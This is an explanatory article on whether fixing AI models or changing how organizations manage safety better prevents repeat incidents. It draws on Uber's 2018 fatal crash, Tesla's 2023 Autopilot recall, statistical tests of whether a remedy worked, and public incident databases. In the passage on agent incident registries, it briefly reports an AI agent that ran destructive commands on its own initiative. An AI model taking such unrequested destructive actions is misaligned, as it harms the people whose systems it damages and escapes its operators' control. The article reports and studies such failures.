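# Model fixes and organizational safety management as ways to prevent repeat AI incidents

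## Two kinds of remedy for an AI failure

When an AI system causes harm, the people responsible for it can change the system itself or change how people build, buy, run and oversee it. Engineers can retrain the system, correct a rule in its code or add a filter. Managers and regulators can add staff, rewrite a purchasing contract, open a reporting line or pass a law. A serious failure often leads to both kinds of change, and specialists disagree about which does more to prevent a repeat.

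The usual name for such a failure is an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on common terms for AI policy, spent more than 18 months on a definition. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have led to harm is an AI hazard. (Safety engineers use "hazard" for the dangerous condition itself, such as a car that cannot recognise a person crossing the road.)

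The words "use" and "indirectly" make the definition wide enough to cover cases where the software did what its makers intended but people were still hurt. Researchers who catalogue incidents also include such cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, follows earlier work in separating technical failures, such as fabricated answers and security holes, from bad incentives, misuse and weak governance.

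### A fatal crash and what the company changed

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, led to most of the possible remedies at once. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

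The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and disregarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It also could not represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed braking for one second. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to step in at such moments, was streaming a television show on her phone.

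Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with a long list of changes. Some of them were model fixes. A **model fix** is a change to the AI system itself, and it can take several forms:

- Retraining fits the model again on new or better data, as when a vendor refits a hospital's risk score on recent patient records.
- A rule change alters explicit instructions in the software. Uber's engineers let the system assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and made it use an object's earlier positions even when the label changed.
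- A **guardrail** is a filter or rule around a model that blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from handing out working malware.
- An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model does, before or after release. Uber ran one when it replayed the crash in simulation with its software of September 2018.

In that replay, according to Uber, the new software recognised the woman at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber ran the test itself, on an event its engineers already knew in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in situations they had not encountered.

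Other changes left the software alone. An **organizational measure** changes how people build, buy, operate, staff, report on or regulate an AI system. Staffing is the simplest kind. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one in the autumn of 2017, and it restored the second operator after the crash. Procurement rules set what a buyer requires before it pays. A hospital, for example, might refuse any tool whose vendor cannot show results on patients like the hospital's own. Regulation imposes requirements from outside the company. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before they test on its roads.

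Reporting culture is harder to define, because it depends on what employees expect to happen when they bring bad news. Uber introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee raise an issue and request a halt to testing. Whether people use such a channel depends a good deal on how the organization treats them. Marais and Leveson write in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, granted pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, reports tripled, and that they fell sixfold when it withdrew the immunity.

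### Safety management systems, in aviation and in a hospital

Uber also began to build a **safety management system**, which is an organization's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, checking that the controls work and training staff. The model comes from aviation. The FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)* describes such a system as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" and divides it into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. To see how these apply, suppose a hospital buys a tool that scores every inpatient's risk of suddenly getting worse.

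*Safety policy* sets out senior management's commitment, the procedures and who is responsible for what. In the hospital, it would name an executive responsible for the tool and state who may switch it off. The board would know that the tool is in use and how it performs. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) have issued guidance on this. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists the guidance's first element as a governance structure that keeps the hospital's governing body informed, and notes that the guidance is not binding.

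*Safety risk management* means looking for what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. The FAA's steps are to describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse and assess the risk, and control it. The system here includes the nurse who receives the alert, so the list of hazards should include more than a wrong score. An alert may arrive after the nurse has already acted, or the tool may send so many that ward staff stop reading them. Hospitals should also ask vendors how they validated the product, whether they can validate it locally and how they checked it for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

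Some hazards come from a system's basic design. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common accuracy measure), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite a tool for allocating care to high-risk patients that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the tool underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. A buyer might catch it by asking what quantity the score was built to predict.

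*Safety assurance* means checking, once the tool is live, that the controls still work. Staff would count the deteriorating patients the tool flagged and those it missed, and count again after every vendor update. If the results were bad, they would return to risk management. This part is the easiest for an organization to have only on paper. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators before the crash, and its reviews of the footage between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. But managers rarely looked at the footage, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked the footage of the operator in Tempe, who on the night of the crash spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

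*Safety promotion* covers training and communication. Nurses and doctors would learn what the score leaves out, and hear about the cases it missed.

The joint guidance covers many of the same topics. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements: governance, risk and bias assessment, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, training, patient privacy, and data security. A hospital can seldom retrain a product it has bought, so nearly all the remedies available to it are organizational.

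A safety management system is slow to build. Uber had its main software changes ready within nine months but expected the safety management system to take four to five years. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, and the NTSB closed its recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. How well the finished system would have worked at Uber is therefore unknown.

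### Remedies that are hard to classify

When Uber returned to public roads, it drove only a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices at no more than 25 mph, where it had previously tested at up to 45. This is an **operating restriction**, which limits where, when or for what a system may be used without changing the model. A car at 25 mph carries less than a third of the energy it has at 45, so the same software error does less damage, and a short loop gives the error fewer chances to occur. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates why such restrictions can work with the example of a gun that fires reliably: the same gun is safe in an empty desert and dangerous in a crowded mall.

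An operating restriction is an organizational measure because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can be built into software. A limit in code applies even when nobody is paying attention, so it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a memo. The NTSB has asked carmakers for safeguards of this kind, to keep driver-assistance systems from running in conditions they weren't designed for. Workplace safety has a ranking of controls that puts removing a hazard above relying on people's behaviour. Either kind of limit protects people only while it is in place. The danger would have returned if Uber had gone back to 45 mph with the old software.

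Some remedies are partly technical and partly organizational. Uber fitted its cars with a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The system consists of a camera and some code, but it doesn't change how the car drives. It prevents a crash only if the operator looks up, and keeps doing so after hearing the chime many times. The system also sends a report to the operator's manager, who watches the video and decides whether to act, and this part of the remedy is clearly organizational. Mixed cases like this can be classified by whether the software or a person has to behave differently to prevent the next accident. The chime works only if a person behaves differently, unlike the jaywalking rule, which changes the software's behavior.

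An evaluation raises a different difficulty because it changes nothing by itself. If engineers find that a new version fails to detect pedestrians in the rain, but a manager may release it anyway, the test has prevented nothing. Kroll and colleagues argue that many famous disasters happened because organizations did not act on what their people knew. People at NASA and its contractors knew about the rubber seal that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the organization did not act on that knowledge. Uber's case was a milder version of the same problem. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing mid-block, and its training course rehearsed that situation, but its software had no category for it.

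An evaluation becomes a remedy when someone must fix the model or hold the release after a bad result, and that person does not report to the team that wants to ship. Uber took a step towards this by making its operational safety team independent of development and testing. Its employees could request a suspension of testing, which is weaker than the power to order one.

### What each view predicts

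Either kind of remedy might have saved the woman's life in Tempe. Uber simulated the crash with its later software and found that the car would have braked in time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. The crash therefore doesn't show which remedy matters more, and the main disagreement is over which would better prevent the next failure.

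If the model caused the failure, correcting the model should end it, regardless of who is in the driver's seat or what the company's culture is like. Reorganizing the company without changing the code should not remove the fault.

If the organization was the cause, correcting the AI model will still prevent that particular accident, but the habits that let the fault through will remain, and the failure should return in another form. Marais and Leveson describe how this could happen: a quick fix removes the visible symptom, and with it the pressure to look deeper, so the underlying problem surfaces somewhere else. In their example, investigators trace an aircraft's rudder failure to poor maintenance and recommend better rudder procedures. But the crews had been skimping on maintenance because managers wanted more aircraft through the hangar, so a different part could fail next. Marais and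 Leveson offer a model of how organizations behave, illustrated with accidents, and do not measure how often this happens.

Dobbe (2025) takes the organizational view further, arguing in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate face recognition can do grave harm when malicious people use it. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots train for surprises and get live measurements. Kroll and colleagues, more cautiously, consider good test results necessary for responsible design, though never enough to establish safety. Dobbe's claim is stronger and easier to check because, if it is right, some organizations should be able to stop the harm while still running a flawed model.

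Both views are hard to disprove. The claim that failures return in "another form" is difficult to test because any large company will have some later failure, and a determined critic can trace most failures to culture. A defender of model fixes can likewise call each new failure a new bug. Much therefore depends on whether a repeat means the same fault, the same kind of danger or the same organization failing again. A failure that returns after a reorganization may also mean only that the reorganization changed little. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office and raised its head to the rank of associate administrator, but Marais and Leveson report that many of the old weaknesses were evident again after the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

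Nine cases test these predictions, ranging from a car recall and a redesigned airliner to welfare systems, AI agents and European law. In each case, people changed the model, the organization or both, and the relevant evidence is whether the failure happened again.

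## How to tell whether a remedy prevented a repeat

People often disagree about whether a remedy worked because they are counting different things as the failure happening again. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements, and one of them drives into a wheelchair user. The engineers find that the software often mistakes wheelchairs for parked bicycles. They also find that disabled residents had complained about the robots for months, in an inbox that nobody read. The engineers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of wheelchairs, and it now recognises them reliably. Three things could still go wrong:

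- A **repeat of the fault** means that the same technical or procedural cause produces the failure again. Here, another robot would have to take a wheelchair for a bicycle, and the retraining has stopped that.
- A **repeat of the hazard** means that the same kind of dangerous event happens again from a different cause. The next winter, a robot recognises a wheelchair user, brakes, slides on ice and hits him.
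- A **repeat by the organization** means that the same organization has a different failure with the same underlying weakness. A year later the company's app shows customers' door codes to strangers, and the first warnings turn out to have been sitting in the unread inbox.

The engineers could truthfully say that their fix worked, although a second wheelchair user is in hospital and the company still ignores its mail. If the company had instead hired someone to read the complaints and left the model alone, it might have caught the door codes early while its robots went on hitting wheelchairs. Counting only repeats of the same fault tends to favour model fixes, while counting every later failure at the company will rarely show that a remedy worked. A fair test therefore requires deciding what kind of repeat counts before anyone looks at the results.

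### How long a clean record has to be

A count of failures means little without the **exposure**, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. This might be miles driven for a car, or patients scored for a hospital's risk score. For the robots, it is the number of times one of them encountered a wheelchair user.

Suppose the company recorded 12 failures in 60,000 such encounters, a rate of 2 in 10,000. After the retraining, the robots go through 10,000 encounters without a failure, when the old rate would have led the company to expect two. If failures are rare and independent of each other, the chance of seeing none when two are expected is e⁻², or about 13.5%. A useless fix would therefore produce this clean record about one time in seven. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure, enough to expect three at the old rate.

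The same reasoning can run backwards, from a clean record to the highest failure rate that could plausibly lie behind it. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. Surgeons know this as the **rule of three**. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors who read of operations with a complication rate of zero, for any n above 30. They took it from the statistician Hanley, whose paper had the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

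| Clean encounters after the fix | Failures expected at the old rate | Chance of a clean record if the fix did nothing | Highest plausible rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 37% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 15,000 | 3 | 5% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 150,000 | 30 | practically zero | 0.2 in 10,000 |

After 15,000 encounters without a failure, the company can only just rule out the old failure rate. It needs 150,000 such encounters to claim that the retraining cut failures by 90%.

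Even these numbers are optimistic, because the old rate isn't known exactly. Twelve failures in 60,000 encounters are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 3.5 in 10,000, and at the low end the company would need about 30,000 clean encounters instead of 15,000. The encounters may not be independent either. If one woman meets the same robot every morning on her way to work, the engineers learn much less from 200 meetings with her than from meetings with 200 different people.

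A single failure after a fix shows that the fault remains if the cause is the same, but the fix may still have made such failures much rarer. For example, Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. The new incidents showed that the hazard remained, but did not by themselves show whether the rate had fallen.

### Why failures rise and fall for other reasons

Companies usually act after a bad spell, and many bad spells end on their own. Suppose the robots work in 30 cities, each with the same underlying average of two failures a month. Chance alone will give at least one city five or more failures in about 80% of months. If managers send a safety team to that city, the expected number of failures there the next month is two even if the team does nothing useful. This is **regression to the mean**, the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by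 a more ordinary one. One protection is to calculate the "before" rate over a long period, rather than over the weeks that prompted the remedy.

By contrast, growing exposure can hide a remedy that works. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbots in the United States encouraged users who were thinking about suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

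For this estimate, Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of its own models and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. The fall in harm per conversation therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's own measurement of its safeguards, scaled up to the whole country. The researchers rate their confidence as medium, and their model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

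Changes in detection are harder to correct for. Many failures are discovered only because somebody reports them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that cut its support staff could see its incident count fall without becoming any safer. A good reporting scheme raises the count, as the FAA's immunity for pilots did. Raw counts therefore understate the benefits of organizational measures in particular, because one of their main effects is to get more problems reported.

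Organizations often make several changes at once. Uber changed its software, staffing and top speed before it returned to public roads, so even a long run without crashes would not have shown which change was responsible.

### Better ways to test a remedy

The easiest improvement is to write down a prediction before the fix goes out. The robot company's engineers could replay the 12 recorded failures through the retrained model. If it handles nine of them correctly, they would predict that the rate will fall by three-quarters, to 0.5 in 10,000, and that accidents on ice will stay as common as before. Over the next 60,000 encounters, they should see about three failures instead of 12. If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 0.2%. If accidents on ice also fall by three-quarters, the likely explanation is a mild winter or quieter streets, and the retraining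 deserves less credit. Replays of known failures tend to overstate how well a fix works, as with Uber's simulation of its own crash, so the real improvement will often be smaller than predicted.

A **comparison group** is a similar set of users, places or machines that did not get the remedy. Suppose the failure rate falls from 2 to 0.5 in 10,000 in cities with the new software, and from 2 to 1.5 in cities without it. Something else was presumably making all the cities safer, so the estimated effect of the software is a drop of 1 in 10,000, not 1.5. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They probably would not have if the company sent the fix to its worst cities first, because regression to the mean would tend to lower the rates in those cities more than in the others.

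In a **staggered rollout**, every city gets the fix, but at different times. The company might update ten cities in March, ten in May and ten in July, and choose the order at random. If failures drop in each group soon after its own update and not earlier, the weather or a change in the law is an unlikely explanation, because either would have affected all the cities at once. Many companies already release software in stages in case an update breaks something, so randomising the order would take little extra work. However, some people have to wait for a safer product, and few regulators would accept a delay for a fault that kills people once the company has a fix it trusts.

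When everyone gets the remedy on the same day, analysts can use an **interrupted time series**. They measure the failure rate at regular intervals for a long time before the change, extend the trend forward and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. If failures were already falling by 3% a month and continue to fall at that rate, the decline is no evidence that the remedy worked. The method can't separate the remedy's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same month, and it needs many measurements, which are hard to get for rare accidents.

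These designs suit software better than management. A company can send an update to ten cities and hold it back from twenty others. A hospital can also introduce a new checklist ward by ward, but most larger organizational measures, including laws and company-wide safety management systems, start everywhere at once. The repeats they are supposed to prevent are also rare and differ from one another. The evidence for a model fix will therefore usually be stronger than the evidence for an organizational measure, even when the two work equally well.

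### What public incident databases can show

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use public databases. Human editors at the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, review submitted reports, mostly from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports automatically in several languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University research institute, lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

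These totals don't show that remedies are failing, because neither comes with a measure of exposure and AI use also grew over these years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, points out that reports increase when the public is interested in AI, and that individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A product's incidents could therefore disappear from the record after a fix only because journalists had lost interest. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, adds that the databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that slow-building harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

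Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, while an editor was searching Balkan news for cases the database had missed. It added 148 between May and July. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributes a cluster from Kosovo in the later batch to his decision to work backwards through the local press, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The count for the period before a remedy can therefore grow long after the remedy is in place.

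There is also no agreed way to count repeats. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database's "variant" label for events whose causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. But a variant may involve another company, or may have happened before the first company fixed anything. Records also differ widely in how many events they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for their chatbot study, they found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two records that described general patterns rather than single cases.

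Few incident records include what the company did next. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Editors had tagged a response for only 48 of them, and 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's definition of a response. Richards and colleagues found only five official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. The companies promised to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

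A newer and more detailed catalogue has the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools instead of only producing text. For 390 of them, the sources do not reveal how any safeguards performed. Successful controls seldom make the news, so the catalogue can't show how often controls succeed. It also depends heavily on a few publishers. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 24% involved real harm rather than a demonstration. Excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that nobody should use the catalogue to estimate failure rates or the effect of controls.

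Such collections are more useful for finding hazards than for judging remedies. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as one in which an agent ran destructive commands on its own, and 87 of them did real harm. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, has an attacker in every case, so a company that relied on it alone would never test for failures without one. A well-documented record can also prove that a particular fault came back, but no number of records can show how often it would have come back without the fix.

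Near misses, events that almost caused harm, could provide better data. They are more common than accidents, so a remedy's effect shows up sooner. If the robots narrowly miss 20 wheelchair users for every one they hit, engineers who count near misses need only a twentieth of the exposure, provided the fix affects both equally. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations make near misses easy to report and turn the reports into new tests and rules. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no such system is widely used for AI. NASA has long collected voluntary reports in aviation, but it warns that they cannot show how often events occur or whether the trend is stable. Automatic logs of near misses from a robot's sensors would be better for measuring a remedy, because the count would not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

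The companies that build and run AI systems already hold much of the data that the public databases lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect comprehensive records of their own incidents, but outsiders cannot analyse records that stay internal. AI-specific reporting laws have so far done little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues counted only three as of May 2026, in the European Union, California and New York, and none requires authorities to publish the reports. Regulators with older powers can sometimes do more. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, demanded data from Tesla to check whether the 2023 recall of Autopilot had worked.

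## Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time and take over whenever the software can't handle a situation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with the system. The recall concerned the warnings and checks that should keep a driver attentive, rather than a broken part or a coding error. Tesla wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that these Autosteer controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

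Tesla also wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the agency's investigation. It maintained that the driver is the car's operator and is responsible for its movement at all times. In June 2022, however, NHTSA had held that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable (IoT World Today, *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Autopilot*, 2022).

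The right remedy depends on why drivers stop paying attention. If they are simply breaking the rules, Tesla only needs to remind them of the rules more clearly. But if the design predictably leads people to stop watching the road, Tesla has to change it until they do watch, or stop relying on them to watch.

### The crashes behind the recall

NHTSA began in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the main investigation, EA22002, in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The remaining 467 were of three types:

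- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on wet tarmac.
- In 111 crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane.

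Most of the evidence that drivers weren't watching comes from the cars' cameras and data logs. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 109 of the frontal crashes had enough data to show how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, and in 19, for ten seconds or more. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver, so the checks were not measuring attention.

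A sample of crashes can't show how often Autopilot users stop watching, or whether they crash more than people who drive unaided. NHTSA acknowledged that nobody knows the true crash rate. For the most part, Tesla's cars send crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier, because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on its use. If a driver tried to correct the car's course by hand, the wheel resisted and Autosteer then switched off, which gave drivers a reason not to steer. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards.

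### Five changes to the software

Tesla sent the remedy to its cars over the air. A letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five changes.

| Change | On by default? | Whom or what it tried to change |
|---|---|---|
| One pull of the stalk starts both features. Steering against Autosteer then cancels both, and the car slows noticeably | No, for cars already on the road. Drivers could switch it on and off | The car's response, so that the driver notices and takes over |
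| Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway | No opt-in mentioned | The driver |
| Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on | No opt-in mentioned | The driver |
| A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | No opt-in mentioned | Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings |
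| Larger warning text, higher on the screen | No opt-in mentioned, but only on the Model 3 and Model Y | The driver |

The recall resembles a model fix in that all five changes were to software, but none of them made Autopilot better at recognising a parked fire engine or a lorry turning across the road. Nearly all of them could prevent a crash only if the driver behaved differently, as with the chime in Uber's test cars. The suspension is a partial exception, because a driver who loses access to Autopilot for a week can't misuse it in that time. None of the changes dealt directly with slippery roads, which accounted for almost a third of the relevant crashes.

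Over-the-air delivery made the recall easy to carry out. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied about 90% of the cars by its first quarterly report, in May 2024. By January 2026 it had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or nearly 99%. These figures measure only whether the cars received the software.

### Why NHTSA questioned the remedy

NHTSA closed EA22002 and on the same day opened a **recall query**, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024), the document that opened the query, lists 20 crashes, with no injuries, in cars that already had the new software. All three types of crash had happened again: nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five cases in which the driver had switched off Autosteer unintentionally.

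NHTSA's engineers had also tested the new software with the cabin camera covered, and the agency told Tesla that they could find no difference from the old software in when the warnings began. NHTSA gave no result for an uncovered camera, so the stricter checks may work when the camera can see the driver, but covering it with tape might be enough to bring back the old timing.

The single-pull setting was the part of the remedy aimed most directly at accidental shutdowns of Autosteer, but owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation, and it had released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce hydroplaning crashes and one to address collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the remedy.

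Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* also quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who doubted that any monitoring technology could force people to pay attention. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. If she is right, many of the frontal crashes would still happen even with much better warnings.

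### What 20 crashes can show

The 20 crashes prove that the remedy did not eliminate the hazard, but they are little evidence of whether the remedy reduced it. In roughly the year to August 2023, NHTSA had found 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 or 18 a month. At that rate, it would have found 75 to 80 in the four and a half months between the start of the recall and the opening of the query, so 20 looks like a large improvement.

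That comparison is too favorable to Tesla. Many cars did not get the update until weeks into the period, and their crashes before the update don't count among the 20. NHTSA's analysis was preliminary, so it may have missed crashes that came to light later. Owners may also have driven fewer miles on Autopilot, or switched to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which the query does not cover.

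NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week after 12 December 2023, split into miles on Autopilot with the remedy, on Autopilot without it, and without Autopilot. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021. Cars still waiting for the update could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because people who are slow to install software may also drive differently. The group would also be small by the end, when only about one car in ten still lacked the update.

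The agency also asked whether Tesla had calculated, for each part of the remedy, what percentage of the targeted crashes it would prevent. For the two separate updates, it asked for the expected and actual reductions in crashes. It wanted to know how many warnings and suspensions there were each week, how many drivers had the single-pull setting on, and which employees had worked on human behaviour.

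No publicly available answers settle the question. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August 2024 to answer the remaining questions. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, and the query still seems to be open as of October 2026.

Later crash counts don't show whether the recall worked. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total and up from 135 in March, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). The total combines Autopilot with FSD and comes without mileage, so the rise could reflect more driving, a worse system or both. In the four fatal cases, Tesla redacted the software version and whether the road was one on which the system should operate.

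Tesla seems to have had more success with a fault in the car itself. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Teslas over sudden, unexpected braking, and early that year Tesla released a software update that didn't depend on drivers changing their habits. The Chinese technology news site TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) lists 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 so far. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The report numbers are also raw counts, and some owners may have stopped complaining, but the drop is very large and the group of cars stayed the same.

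### How drivers adapt to reminders

Most of the Autopilot remedy assumes that a driver who gets more warnings will watch the road more. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have relevant data (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). They followed 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, so the results describe Autopilot before the recall.

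At that time, the system judged drivers' attention by steering wheel movement. If it detected none for a while, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light on the screen, then sounded tones if the driver did not respond. If the driver still did nothing, it eventually slowed the car and disabled Autosteer for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel ended this sequence, and on 126 occasions drivers did so with a knee or another part of the body.

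The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that stopped at the first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. This looks like automation complacency, but the drivers had also learned how long they could leave the wheel alone before the warnings became unpleasant.

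Reminders do change behaviour, but not always in the way their designers want. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, as saying that escalating reminders are very effective at getting drivers to act, but that better safeguards are needed to make them more attentive. Tesla's one-week suspension is a much harsher penalty than losing Autosteer for one trip, so it may deter people from ignoring warnings, but it may also teach them to respond just in time. In the IIHS study, full lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects that person's behaviour.

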